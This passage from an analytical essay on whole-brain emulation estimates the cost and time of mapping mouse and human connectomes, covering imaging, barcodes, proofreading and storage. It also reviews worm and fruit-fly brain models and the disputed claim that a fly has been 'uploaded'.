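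Imaging a cubic millimetre of expanded mouse tissue, a thousand times LICONN's volume, on one microscope in about ten weeks would confirm the imaging price, provided software can follow the axons from slice to slice. If people have to repair most of the axon crossings between slices by hand, the cost will have shifted from microscopes to proofreading.

### Matching pieces by their barcodes

In PRISM, the method that E11 Bio developed, viruses carry genes for a set of marker proteins into the neurons of a living animal, and each neuron makes a random subset of the proteins. After the animal's death, the researchers expand the tissue, stain a few of the markers with fluorescent antibodies, photograph them, wash the stain out and repeat with the next few. Software then records which markers each piece of a neuron contains. Two pieces with the same combination probably belong to the same cell,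 even if the tissue between them is damaged or the software failed to trace the neuron from one to the other.

When an imaging error leaves a section missing from an ordinary map, the software can lose track of every axon that crosses the gap. Barcodes could let it pick up the same axons on the far side.

Payne's preview of the pilot used 18 markers, which allow 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations, plenty for a small volume. At the density of the MICrONS block, a hundredth of a cubic millimetre contains about 1,200 neurons. If all combinations are equally likely, fewer than one in 200 of these neurons would share a barcode with another, but in a full cubic millimetre more than a third would. Across a whole mouse brain, each combination would belong to about 270 neurons on average. Software can use position to rule out most of the neurons that share a barcode, but giving 99% of neurons a unique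 barcode would take about 33 markers.

Real barcodes are also noisier than this arithmetic assumes. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that neurons make and transport the proteins unevenly, so the far end of an axon may carry a slightly different barcode from its cell body. If software read each marker correctly 98% of the time, it would read all 18 correctly on only 70% of pieces. It would have to accept near matches, which reduces the number of barcodes it can reliably tell apart.

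The harder problem is getting barcodes into the neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a virus injected into the bloodstream reaches 5% to 20% of the brain's cells, and they expect that better viruses, dense injections into the brain, or a combination of methods will be necessary. Breeding mice that carry the genes from birth would avoid the injections but would not by itself distribute the proteins more evenly.

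The share of neurons that barcodes label limits how much correction labour they can save. If unlabelled neurons take as long to correct as they do now, labelling 20% of neurons removes at most 20% of the labour, and labelling 90% cuts it tenfold at best. To match PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain, barcodes would have to label nearly 99% of neurons. These limits are a little too strict, because labelled neighbours make an unlabelled axon easier to follow, but good results from a few bright neurons are still weak evidence of what a mouse connectome would cost.

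E11's evidence so far is its sparse pilot of 0.01 cubic millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues say that whole-brain connectomics with barcodes is not currently possible, and that researchers will have to check barcoded maps against electron microscope maps of similar small samples to measure how many neurons and synapses the barcodes capture.

E11's next block should come with two percentages, the share of neurons with a readable barcode and the share of barcode matches that hand tracing confirms. Both will matter more than the block's volume. If at least 90% of neurons in a dense block had readable barcodes, the $100 million price would be believable. If the share stays near 20%, barcodes will still be useful for tracing selected cells, but the labour savings will have to come from software such as PATHFINDER.

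### The budget rebuilt

The table below estimates the cost of mapping one mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres. The low column assumes light microscopy at a tenth of Wellcome's imaging cost, a hundredfold saving on segmentation (Payne's most optimistic figure), and proofreading at PATHFINDER's rate by workers paid $10 an hour. The middle column assumes electron microscopy, the imaging method on which Google tested PATHFINDER, with Payne's smaller, tenfold saving on segmentation and proofreaders paid $75 an hour. The high column uses Wellcome's highest imaging figure and its full segmentation cost, and assumes that proofreading becomes only five times faster than the old baseline.

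| Line | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $25 million | $250 million | $300 million |
| Alignment and segmentation | $8 million | $80 million | $800 million |
| Image storage | $8 million | $8 million | $1 billion |
| Proofreading | $74 million | $560 million | $9.4 billion |
| Total | $115 million | $900 million | $11.5 billion |

Payne puts the cost of keeping the raw images in the cloud at more than $1 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a method that compresses such images 128-fold without harming the reconstruction, which would bring the cost down to about $8 million. Barcodes would raise the cost, because every marker adds another set of images. Imaging 18 markers at full resolution would multiply the data and the microscope time by 19. Imaging them at half the resolution in each direction would multiply both by a little over three.

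None of the columns includes antibodies, gels, barcode delivery, buildings or method development. The low column's $25 million for imaging is also small. Spread over 74 confocal microscopes, it is about $340,000 each for purchase, repairs and five years of operators. Replacing it with the $150–250 million that Schons budgets for infrastructure raises the low total to $240–340 million, consistent with his "low hundreds of millions".

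That makes the later of his two figures possible, though it is still a best case. It assumes that PATHFINDER's rate holds for expanded tissue and for a whole brain, and that proofreaders cost $10 an hour. The $100 million figure also requires either almost free proofreading or infrastructure that serves several brains. Payne describes even lower marginal costs, of tens of millions of dollars or perhaps $10 million, but the title of the blog post he cites for the $10 million includes the condition "if it eliminates proofreading".

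The middle column is the better basis for a forecast because it stays as close as possible to the conditions under which Google tested PATHFINDER. Its total of $900 million is nine times Schons's price and roughly a tenth of the lowest Wellcome total. Most of the uncertainty comes from the labour rate. If people covered 33,600 cubic micrometres an hour instead of 67,200, the total would rise by $560 million. Paying them $25 an hour instead of $75 would cut it by about $370 million.

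The five-year schedule is demanding even at the claimed rate. If proofreading took three of the five years, the project would need about 1,240 full-time proofreaders, compared with 29 for the male fly. The three fly maps with published labour figures took about 127 person-years in total, and the mouse would need 29 times that.

A fruit fly connectome could test the price sooner. Schons, again assuming automated proofreading, expects one to cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. At his rate for a person-year, proofreading alone would cost about $6.6 million for the male fly, and $300,000 would pay for only two person-years. If a team captured the same share of connections (40%) in another fly with two person-years of proofreading, the mouse figures would be much easier to believe. If the next fly map again takes 30 or 40 person-years, then either the new software doesn't transfer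 well to fly tissue, whose fibres are finer, or proofreading is further from automation than Schons assumes.

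## Estimating the work and cost of a human connectome

The largest piece of human brain mapped finely enough to show synapses measures about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Shapson-Coe and colleagues published the map in 2024, using a slab of temporal cortex 170 micrometres thick, taken from a woman during epilepsy surgery. Most of the entries below come from Zanichelli and colleagues, and the imaging time and the microscope's price from *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*.

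| Entry | Human cortex sample |
|---|---|
| **Completeness** | |
| Neurons included | About 16,000 of 86 billion |
| Neurons proofread | 104, or 0.65% of those in the sample |
| Synapses attached | 150 million detected; share with a known neuron on both sides unknown |
| Individuals | One woman |
| Extent | 1.05 mm³ of temporal cortex |
| **Clock** | |
| End | Published 2024; proofreading still under way |
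| **Cost** | |
| Equipment | About $4 million for the microscope |
| Imaging | 326 days on one 61-beam electron microscope |
| Proofreading | More than 3.5 hours for each finished neuron |
| First-of-a-kind cost | Unknown |

The map seems to have changed little since. In September 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still listed it as the largest human sample, with 104 finished neurons, though they noted that proofreading continues. In 2026 Brown and colleagues released proofreading decisions, including some on human tissue. These can help train and test software, but they are not finished neurons.

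Correcting all 16,000 neurons at 3.5 hours each would take 28 person-years. That would cover only the parts of each neuron inside the slab, and a long axon soon leaves a slab 170 micrometres thick. The sample also leaves out the cerebellum, which holds about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons in a tenth of its volume. Multiplying the sample's proofreading time by 1.2 million is therefore a poor way to estimate the time for a whole brain, though the same scaling works for imaging, where the cost depends on volume.

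### Electron microscopes

The microscope time *T* depends on the volume of tissue *V*, the volume of one voxel *v* and the number of voxels *r* that a microscope records per second, averaged over months and including downtime:

*T* = *V* / (*v* × *r*)

Zanichelli and colleagues project that twenty 91-beam electron microscopes could image a mouse brain with 10-nanometre voxels in about four years, or 80 microscope-years, if each sustained 200 million voxels a second. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume, so it would take about 190,000 microscope-years at the same speed and resolution.

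Jefferis and others estimated in 2023 that imaging a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes, or 300,000 microscope-years. This is closer to the estimate based on the mouse projection than it looks, because the two assume different imaging speeds. With 10-nanometre voxels, 300,000 microscope-years implies about 127 million voxels a second. The best machines sustain 100 to 200 million, and the mouse projection uses the top of that range. At the bottom, the human brain would take 380,000 microscope-years.

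Other microscopes give higher totals, partly because they use smaller voxels. The speeds in the table are calculated from the published volumes and times.

| Basis for the estimate | Voxel (nm) | Voxels per second | Microscope-years for a human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zanichelli and colleagues' mouse projection, scaled up | 10 × 10 × 10 | 200 million | 190,000 |
| 30,000 microscopes for a decade | 10 × 10 × 10 (assumed) | 127 million | 300,000 |
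| Fastest microscope in *Comparative prospects*, as listed | 3.6 × 3.6 × 45 | 196 million | 333,000 |
| The same microscope, running 65% of the time | 3.6 × 3.6 × 45 | 134 million | 490,000 |
| Speed achieved on the human sample | 4 × 4 × 33 | 67 million | about 1 million |

The 333,000 figure seems to leave out downtime. *Comparative prospects* also gives the builders' projection that four of these machines at 65% uptime would image a cubic millimetre in 37 days. That works out to 490,000 microscope-years for a whole human brain.

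Only the last row gives a speed that a team has sustained on human tissue, and it is a third of the speed used to calculate the 190,000 figure. That team's microscope had 61 beams rather than 91, which explains part of the gap. Until someone runs a 91-beam machine at 200 million voxels a second for a year, 190,000 is better treated as a lower limit for electron microscopy than as a central estimate.

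Cutting the tissue would take far less machine time than imaging it. *Comparative prospects* estimates that 200 automatic slicing machines could section a human brain in about 11 years, or roughly 1% of the imaging time. The difficulty is avoiding losses. The brain would yield about 3.3 billion sections, each 40 nanometres thick and 3 millimetres square, with a total area of 30,000 square metres. MICrONS needed 28,000 sections.

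### Light microscopes and expanded tissue

Imaging a human brain would take about 890,000 microscope-years at the speed reported for LICONN, which traced neurons in expanded mouse cortex. But the LICONN team used a standard confocal microscope. ExA-SPIM, a light-sheet microscope from the Allen Institute, records 946 million voxels a second, about 56 times LICONN's rate. Imaging the same number of voxels at that rate would take about 16,000 microscope-years, a twelfth of the lowest electron microscope figure.

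That estimate combines LICONN's sample preparation with ExA-SPIM's speed, and nobody has yet used the two together. ExA-SPIM is fast because it photographs large fields at low magnification, but it only resolves details about 1,000 nanometres wide in the expanded gel. Matching LICONN, which resolves details 20 nanometres wide in the original tissue, by swelling alone would require 50-fold expansion in each direction, compared with LICONN's 16-fold. The gel from one human brain would then fill 150 cubic metres. The dye would also be about 30 times more dilute than in LICONN's gel, and dimmer samples usually need longer exposures, which would slow the imaging.

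Zanichelli and colleagues are more hopeful. They describe a custom lens in development that should resolve 50 to 150 nanometres with 3- to 12-fold expansion. Even 50 nanometres is two and a half times coarser than LICONN's resolution. *Comparative prospects* leaves ExA-SPIM out of its tables because, even with 24-fold expansion, its voxels would still be about 42 nanometres wide and 104 nanometres deep.

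Its own fastest pairing would take about 11,400 microscope-years. It uses a light-sheet microscope that images the top of a gel, then dissolves that layer with ultraviolet light before imaging the next. Wang and colleagues used it to image a mouse olfactory bulb, which measured 259 cubic millimetres after twofold expansion, in ten days. Their images were good enough to reconstruct axons but not some dendrites and synapses, so the estimate assumes 4.5-fold expansion, which Wang and colleagues did not try. Dissolving each layer would also prevent staining it again later, which protein barcodes require.

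Two other light-sheet microscopes in the same table, each paired with 24-fold expansion, would need 373,000 and 545,000 microscope-years, no better than electron microscopes. Light microscopes are cheaper, at $100,000 to $300,000 each, but they save microscope time only if the optics are both fast and sharp.

### Correcting the neurons

At PATHFINDER's claimed rate of 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 3,700 person-years. A human brain would take 17.9 billion hours, or about 9 million person-years. Finishing in ten years would require about 900,000 people working full time. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that more than 5,000 people in the world work on brain emulation and overlapping fields.

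Proofreading a human connectome would cost $1.3 trillion in labour at $75 an hour, or $180 billion at $10 an hour. So even if a team finished the mouse connectome and fully confirmed the claimed rate, the human map would still be unaffordable. Cutting the human proofreading bill to $10 billion would take a further 134-fold improvement at the higher wage, or 18-fold at the lower one.

Schons calculates that for a connectome to cost about $1 billion, the whole process from slicing to proofreading must cost no more than $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human. At $75 an hour, one cent pays for about half a second of a proofreader's time.

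The labour may not grow 2,400-fold from mouse to human. It would grow about 1,200-fold if it followed the number of neurons. It could grow even less if it followed the number of synapses, since the human sample has about 143 million detected synapses per cubic millimetre and the mouse block has 523 million. Some of that difference may come from the detection software, but if it held across the brain, the human total would fall to about 2.4 million person-years. Longer axons would increase the labour, because each extra millimetre is another place where the software can lose track of the axon. Even with these adjustments, a human connectome would need a large improvement beyond what a mouse project requires.

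Full automation would replace wages with computing costs, which could still be large for a human brain. *Comparative prospects* reports an estimate by Schmidt and colleagues that RoboEM, a program that corrects tracing errors, costs a 400th as much as human proofreading of equal accuracy. If that saving applied to the older proofreading rate of 800 cubic micrometres an hour, at $75 an hour, correcting the tracing of a human brain would cost about $280 billion. This figure is only a rough guide, because Schmidt and colleagues started from a different baseline.

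### Storing and moving the images

Estimates of the raw data range from about 206 to 2,800 exabytes. The low figure, from *Comparative prospects*, assumes 18-nanometre voxels and one byte per voxel. The high figure, from Zanichelli and colleagues, assumes 10-nanometre voxels, two bytes per voxel and a large brain. The smaller voxels account for a nearly sixfold difference and the extra byte for another factor of two.

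At the 2023 price of about $11 a terabyte, hard disks would cost $2.3 billion for 206 exabytes and $26 billion for 2,400 exabytes, the middle of the higher range. The 128-fold compression assumed in the mouse budget would reduce the 2,400 exabytes to 19 and the cost of the disks to about $200 million.

Commercial cloud storage costs far more than bare disks. Payne's figure of more than $1 billion for one mouse brain works out to at least $1,000 a terabyte, and at that price even the compressed human images would cost $19 billion. The cloud price includes electricity, spare copies, replacements and staff, which the price of bare disks leaves out. A project on this scale would almost certainly build its own storage, so its costs should fall between the two.

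A ten-year scan of a human brain at 10 nanometres would produce about 3.8 terabytes a second, or a mouse brain's worth of data every 36 hours. Each microscope would send only about 200 megabytes a second, which an ordinary network can carry. The bottleneck is the central system, which must align, compress and trace the combined stream as fast as it arrives.

A project that compressed its images as they arrived could still afford to keep the raw images for a month, so the team could check doubtful areas before deleting the originals. A month of raw images would fill about 10 exabytes, or $110 million of disks.

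### Where the published costs come from

The table shows the three mouse budgets from the test of the $100 million claim, with every line multiplied by 2,400 because each grows with volume.

| Line | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $60 billion | $600 billion | $720 billion |
| Alignment and segmentation | $19 billion | $190 billion | $1.9 trillion |
| Image storage | $19 billion | $19 billion | $2.4 trillion |
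| Proofreading | $180 billion | $1.3 trillion | $22.5 trillion |
| Total | $280 billion | $2.2 trillion | $27.5 trillion |

Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions each. He multiplies his mouse costs by 1,000, uses current prices for microscopes and storage, and assumes that software will do nearly all the proofreading. Without proofreading, the low column totals $98 billion, close to his estimate.

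His multiplier of 1,000 makes his estimate look lower than his own mouse budget implies, because a human brain has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. One mouse connectome costs $180–340 million in that budget, which scales to $180–340 billion at his multiplier and $430–820 billion by volume. The later mouse brains, at $30–90 million each, scale to $30–90 billion and $70–220 billion respectively.

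His lower price for later brains also depends on reusing the microscopes. Twenty microscopes could image one mouse brain in four years and then start on the next, but a human brain would occupy tens of thousands of microscopes for a decade. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that maintaining an advanced electron microscope for three to five years costs about as much as buying it, so one human brain would use up much of the microscopes' working life. The gap between the cost of the first brain and the cost of later ones should therefore be smaller for humans than for mice.

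Elsewhere in the essay, Schons estimates that the first human emulation would cost "tens of billions". That is less than his estimate for the connectome alone, though an emulation would need a connectome and much else. His connectome estimate uses today's prices, so the two estimates are consistent only if microscopes, storage and computing become much cheaper before the work starts.

The imaging cost in the middle column may be too high. It comes from the Wellcome forecast, which allows $10–15 million per microscope. The fastest electron microscope in *Comparative prospects* is a modified second-hand machine that costs about $500,000. If each machine lasted five years and needed another $500,000 of maintenance over that time, 490,000 microscope-years would cost about $98 billion, a sixth of the middle figure. Hiring time at existing facilities would cost far more. Zanichelli and colleagues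 give rates of $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, and even at the lower rate, 190,000 microscope-years would cost $1.7 trillion.

The total could also, in theory, be in the single-digit billions of dollars. An ExA-SPIM microscope costs $175,000 to $250,000, so the 16,000 needed to scan a human brain in one year would cost $2.8–4.0 billion. Storing the compressed images on bare disks would add $0.2 billion. The cost of preparing the tissue depends on the size of the pieces. A whole human brain cut into slices 60 micrometres thick would cover 20 square metres. If each piece took a technician an hour and a half, pieces a centimetre square would take 150 person-years and cost $23 million, while pieces a millimetre square would take 15,000 person-years and cost $2.3 billion.

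That brings the total to roughly $3–7 billion, assuming sharper optics than ExA-SPIM has and excluding segmentation and proofreading. Segmentation alone would cost $19 billion at Payne's most optimistic rate.

| Total | What produces it |
|---|---|
| $3–7 billion | Light-sheet microscopes at a resolution they have not reached; free segmentation and proofreading; bare disks |
| Tens of billions | Schons, later brains: microscopes already paid for; automated proofreading |
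| About $100 billion | Schons, first brain: a mouse's cost times 1,000; automated proofreading |
| $280 billion | Cheap light microscopes; PATHFINDER's rate; proofreaders at $10 an hour |
| $2.2 trillion | Electron microscopes; PATHFINDER's rate; proofreaders at $75 an hour |

The cost estimates range about 700-fold, from $3 billion to $2.2 trillion, and proofreading is the largest reason. In the middle column, removing proofreading saves $1.3 trillion, while replacing the electron microscopes with the cheapest light-sheet microscopes saves about $600 billion.

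### What more money can shorten

Imaging is easy to divide among machines. A project could do 190,000 microscope-years of work with 19,000 microscopes in ten years or 190,000 microscopes in one. The one-year scan would cost more because it would use only a fraction of each microscope's working life. At $4 million each, the microscopes would cost $76 billion for the ten-year scan and $760 billion for the one-year scan. Storage, computing and proofreading can be divided in the same way, although a project would struggle to recruit and train 900,000 proofreaders at any wage.

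More money would help much less with preserving the tissue. In animal studies, researchers pump fixative through the brain as the animal dies, so the fine structure has no time to decay. They can't do that to a person. The human sample didn't have this problem because it came from surgery on a living patient, but a whole brain must come from a donor who has died, and every hour before the fixative reaches the tissue risks damage to the thinnest fibres.

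Zanichelli and colleagues report that samples about a millimetre thick have worked reliably, but smooth cuts at that thickness are harder to make in bigger brains. *Comparative prospects* finds no proper method yet for cutting tissue blocks either before or after expansion. A well-funded laboratory could test more ideas at once, but that wouldn't guarantee finding one that works.

Rehearsals also have to happen in order. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that discovers halfway through that a stain has failed or a needed marker is missing can't start again with the same brain. A sensible sponsor would wait for at least one complete mouse connectome, and probably one from a larger mammal, before committing $100 billion. At 10 nanometres, a mouse brain would produce about one exabyte of data, a marmoset brain about 12 and a macaque brain about 208, so each step would test the pipeline at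 roughly ten times the previous scale or more.

*Comparative prospects* guesses that a human connectome from expanded tissue might be feasible 25 to 50 years after the paper's 2024 date, or between 2049 and 2074, but calls this highly uncertain. It expects a connectome made with electron microscopy to take "a very long time" and recommends exploring X-ray methods before anyone spends heavily on either approach.

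### Human brain scans that are not connectomes

A complete scan of a human brain may arrive long before a human connectome, and journalists could easily confuse the two. SYNAPSE, a collaboration among about ten synchrotrons (large machines that produce intense X-rays), aims to image an entire human brain at a resolution of 0.3 micrometres. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it has reached a scanning speed of one cubic millimetre a minute. At that speed, one beamline could scan a human brain in 2.3 years, and ten could in under three months.

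A resolution of 0.3 micrometres (300 nanometres) is six times the width of the thinnest axons. A scan that coarse can show where cells lie and where bundles of long fibres run, but not which neurons connect to each other. SYNAPSE has no plans to reach synaptic detail. Finishing its scan would be an achievement in handling a whole human brain and would provide useful evidence about cutting and aligning large pieces of tissue, but it should barely change estimates of the imaging or proofreading that a connectome requires.

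Data size is a poor way to tell whether a brain map is a connectome. SYNAPSE expects to need about an exabyte for one human brain, roughly what a mouse connectome would take if imaged at 10 nanometres.

The X-ray work could become more relevant if researchers expanded the tissue first, as one theoretical proposal suggests. With 16-fold expansion, a resolution of 300 nanometres in the gel corresponds to about 19 nanometres in the original tissue. The gel would have 4,096 times the volume of the brain, and imaging it at SYNAPSE's next target speed of 0.2 cubic millimetres a second would take about 780 beamline-years, a twentieth of the light-sheet estimate. Nobody has shown that X-rays can trace neurons densely in expanded tissue at close to that speed.

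Some brain maps made with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) are also called connectomes, but they show the strength of the links between regions. In the MRI data behind one simulation of the human brain, each voxel was 3 millimetres on a side, enough to hold nearly two million neurons. An announcement should count toward the human milestone only if the voxels are no more than about 20 nanometres wide and the team states how many neurons people or tested software have corrected. The record so far is 104 corrected neurons.

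## The delay between a connectome and a working emulation

No animal has both a finished connectome and a working emulation, so nobody can yet measure the delay between the two. The worm and the fly have finished connectomes, and the time since each was finished gives a minimum delay for that species. The table scores the main models of each species by what they reproduce.

| Animal | Connectome | What models reproduce by 2026 | What they lack | Delay so far |
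|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 1986 | Crawling in a simulated body | Learning, most other behaviour | 40 years |
| Adult fly | 2024 (brain) | Feeding and grooming circuits; approach to odours in a simulated body | Most behaviour, internal states, normal background activity | 2 years |
| Larval zebrafish | Expected soon | Basic whole-brain activity | A finished connectome to build on | Not started |
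| Mouse | None | Activity in a patch of visual cortex | Real wiring, the rest of the brain | Not started |
| Human | None | 86 billion simplified neurons running at once | Real wiring, behaviour | Not started |

### The worm

BAAIWorm, one of the most advanced worm models, connects a simulated nervous system to a simulated body that crawls. It can't learn because its synapses have fixed strengths. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of brain models, classifies this kind of worm model as covering one type of behaviour, well short of a digital copy of the whole nervous system.

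Computing power can't explain the 40-year wait. Schons says a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, and the worm has 302. Modellers lacked the data to set each neuron's values. Connection strengths for the whole animal became available only with the 2019 maps, so a forecaster could reasonably measure the delay from then, which makes it seven years so far.

The best recordings of neural activity so far capture about half the neurons of a worm held still and less than a third of those in a worm moving freely. Moving worms are harder to record because the head swings by nearly twice its own width every second and the body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow.

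Schons mentions this to answer critics who see the lack of a worm emulation as proof that emulating larger brains is hopeless. He is right that a tiny animal can be harder to record than a bigger one. But if missing recordings explain the worm's delay, forecasters should worry more about the mouse and the human, because researchers can record a far smaller share of their neurons.

### What the fly's wiring predicts

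Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the whole fly brain in the same issue of *Nature* as the FlyWire map. It treats every neuron as the same simple unit, with a voltage *v* that drifts back to a resting level *v*₀ and a synaptic input *g* that fades:

*τ*ₘ d*v*/d*t* = *v*₀ − *v* + *g*,  *τ*ₛ d*g*/d*t* = −*g*

The resting level is −52 millivolts, and the neuron fires when *v* passes −45. The time constants *τ*ₘ and *τ*ₛ are 20 and 5 milliseconds. A spike that arrives through *n* synapses adds 0.275 × *n* millivolts to *g*, or subtracts that amount if the sending neuron is inhibitory. Shiu's team fitted only the 0.275 value, choosing it so that sugar would activate a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts.

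According to these equations, one spike through *n* synapses raises a resting neuron's voltage by at most about 0.043 × *n* millivolts. The voltage must rise by 7 millivolts for the neuron to fire, so about 160 synapses must act together. Fewer synapses can make it fire only if several spikes arrive in quick succession.

The model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on living flies confirmed most of the predictions. Most of the simulated brain stayed silent. Its neurons fire only when the stimulus reaches them, so the model can't show an inhibitory neuron lowering another cell's resting activity.

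In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues ran the broadest test of how much the wiring explains. They applied Shiu's equations and parameter values to the female map that includes the nerve cord, without fitting any parameters. They stimulated 15 pathways whose role in behaviour is known from experiments and judged the results by criteria they had written down beforehand. To pass, a pathway also had to stop working when they shuffled each neuron's partners.

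Seven pathways passed outright, including the response to sugar, its suppression by bitter tastes, and the detection of approaching objects that triggers escape. Four failed, and four passed only under a special condition. For example, the giant fibre, which triggers the fly's escape jump, has only 13 chemical synapses onto the jump motor neuron, far fewer than the 160 or so needed for a single spike. In a living fly, gap junctions also connect the two cells, but the map doesn't include them. When the team added a connection equivalent to 104 synapses on each side, the motor neuron began to respond, and at 208 it fired every time the giant fibre did.

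Pathways that supplied at least 2% of their target's input worked at some level of stimulation, while those that supplied 0.03% or less did not. Modellers can use these figures as a rough guide to which parts of a wiring-only model to trust, at least with Shiu's value for synaptic strength.

The model was much worse at simulating smell. In a living fly, an odour activates 5% to 10% of the Kenyon cells, which encode odours in the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about smells. In the model, every odour activated about 68% of them, and they kept firing after the odour had gone. The main cause was a class of neurons that excite their neighbours partly through electrical synapses in the animal, but through strong chemical synapses in the model.

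In *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, Asis (2026) found much the same fault in a model built on FlyWire, where different odours activated almost the same set of neurons. Minnick and colleagues fixed it by cutting the strength of those synapses to 15%. Asis instead reversed the sign of 44 neurons and made another class of connection eight times as strong. Both repairs brought the share of active Kenyon cells close to the real fly's, so a modeller can't determine which is right from the wiring and this one measurement.

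### Flies in simulated bodies

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up that aims to emulate the human brain, released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to groom itself and eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly". Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more modest system, in which Shiu, who worked on the project, and his colleagues joined his brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of the fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, software turns events such as a taste of sugar into activity in the model's sensory neurons. It then uses the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain to switch on the body's controllers for walking, grooming and feeding.

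Those controllers already contain the movements. Eon acknowledges that it chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, that the visual activity in the video is "somewhat 'decorative'", and that learning and hormonal changes are largely missing. The model also leaves out the nerve cord, which turns the brain's commands into leg movements in a real fly.

Other researchers rejected the claim. According to the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a few rules such as "if dust, groom" would have produced much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body programmed to balance and walk can make even random signals look like behaviour. In Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, says he told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

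In *The digital sphinx*, neuroscientists at the University of Washington used a worm's connectome to control a simulated fly body and trained the software that linked the two. The body learned to walk like a fly, although a worm has no legs. The paper's reviewers agreed that realistic movement alone doesn't validate an emulation, but they wanted the missing controls, such as a shuffled connectome. One of them noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the training may have used real rhythms in the worm's circuits.

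The same problem affects any model that trains a controller around a connectome. The fly in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), for example, may walk well because of the training. Janelia's male fly map set off a wave of online demonstrations in September 2026. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) found that most of those whose code Mineault could examine did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the fly that played Beat Saber, a rhythm video game, said it was overtrained on one track. Mineault still considers running a full loop through an intact connectome a research problem.

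Minnick and colleagues put their untrained network in the NeuroMechFly body and let 20 simulated flies, which differed only in their random inputs and starting conditions, search nine arenas for 32 odour sources. The flies reached 95% of the sources. They reached 18% when the team shuffled every neuron's partners as a control, and 2% when the team replayed the same leg commands with the senses cut off.

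This is the best evidence so far that a fly's wiring can guide behaviour in a simulated body, but the connectome's contribution was small. A hand-written rule set the direction of each turn from the difference in odour between the fly's left and right sides. The network supplied only one number to that rule, a measure of how attractive the odour was. When the team removed the mushroom body in one arena, the flies found nothing, but they found every source again once the team fixed the number at a constant. The steering neurons also turned the silent model away from the side that a living fly would turn towards, until the team added background input.

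### Models of mouse and human brains

Mouse models cover pieces of cortex. The Allen Institute describes a model of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons, while Schons gives 50,000 for a model of the same kind, perhaps counting only its more detailed core. Because people have corrected the reconstructions of so few mouse axons, modellers have to fill in most connections from statistics, such as how often one type of cell connects to another. Models like these can still help check the software that analyses electrode recordings. Researchers have used a detailed model of rat cortex to produce artificial recordings in which the true time of every spike is known.

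The largest simulation of a human brain modeled all 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors at Fudan University in 2024. It took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Schons estimates that, if the hardware improves, the simplest model of a whole mouse brain could run on 20 processors and that of a human brain on 20,000. Computing may slow human emulation somewhat, but it is a minor expense for mouse emulation.

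### Why the delay may grow with brain size

Recording is much harder in large brains. The table gives the largest number of individual neurons that researchers have recorded at once. The human row assumes an implanted electrode array, which usually records up to 1,000 neurons.

| Animal | Neurons recorded at once | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 150 | 50% |
| Larval zebrafish | About 70,000 | 70–80%, depending on the total |
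| Mouse | About 1 million | 1.4% |
| Human | Up to about 1,000 | One in 86 million |

The best mouse recordings read a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second. According to Schons, recording a whole brain requires 200 readings a second from every neuron, which is 14 billion a second for a mouse and 17 trillion for a human. Those totals are 700 and about 860,000 times the rate of the best mouse recordings.

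In the 1980s, researchers could take about 1,000 readings a second from five cells, and the rate has since doubled roughly every three years. If that continued, researchers would be able to record a whole mouse brain in the early 2050s and a whole human brain around 2080. The trend may not continue, because light can't reach neurons deep in a large brain and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through.

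Anyone who wants a mouse or human emulation sooner will have to infer most neurons' activity from their structure. Researchers would record neural activity in small animals, map the same animals' brains, and learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape, connections and proteins. They would then use this to predict the behaviour of neurons that nobody has recorded. Schons calls this approach speculative but surprisingly underexplored. He suggests a series of studies, each costing perhaps tens of millions of dollars, to find out what data it needs, which might include hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few.

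Wiring alone predicted seven of the fly's 15 pathways, but Minnick and colleagues note that signals in the worm spread differently from what its anatomy predicts. Mineault points out that fly brains are very alike and that their wiring determines much of what they do, whereas learning shapes much more of what mammalian cortex does. A method that works in flies could therefore fail in mice.

### Schons's forecasts

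Schons has published dates and costs for all three sizes of brain. The fly and zebrafish dates count from 2026, and the last column adds his error margins.

| First emulation | Date | Cost | With his error margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or larval zebrafish | 3–8 years, or 2029–2034 | About $100 million | None given |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | 2040s; $10 billion |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions | About 2070 to the late 2090s; hundreds of billions |

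Schons calls the mouse and human figures optimistic, and both depend on a fly-sized emulation succeeding first. The fly-sized forecast depends on someone providing the $100 million. In May 2026 the Allen Institute gave the same three to eight years for the fly and zebrafish, but its article draws on Schons and one of his co-authors, so it isn't an independent forecast. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that much of the fly neuroscience community had thought an uploaded fly was probably decades away.

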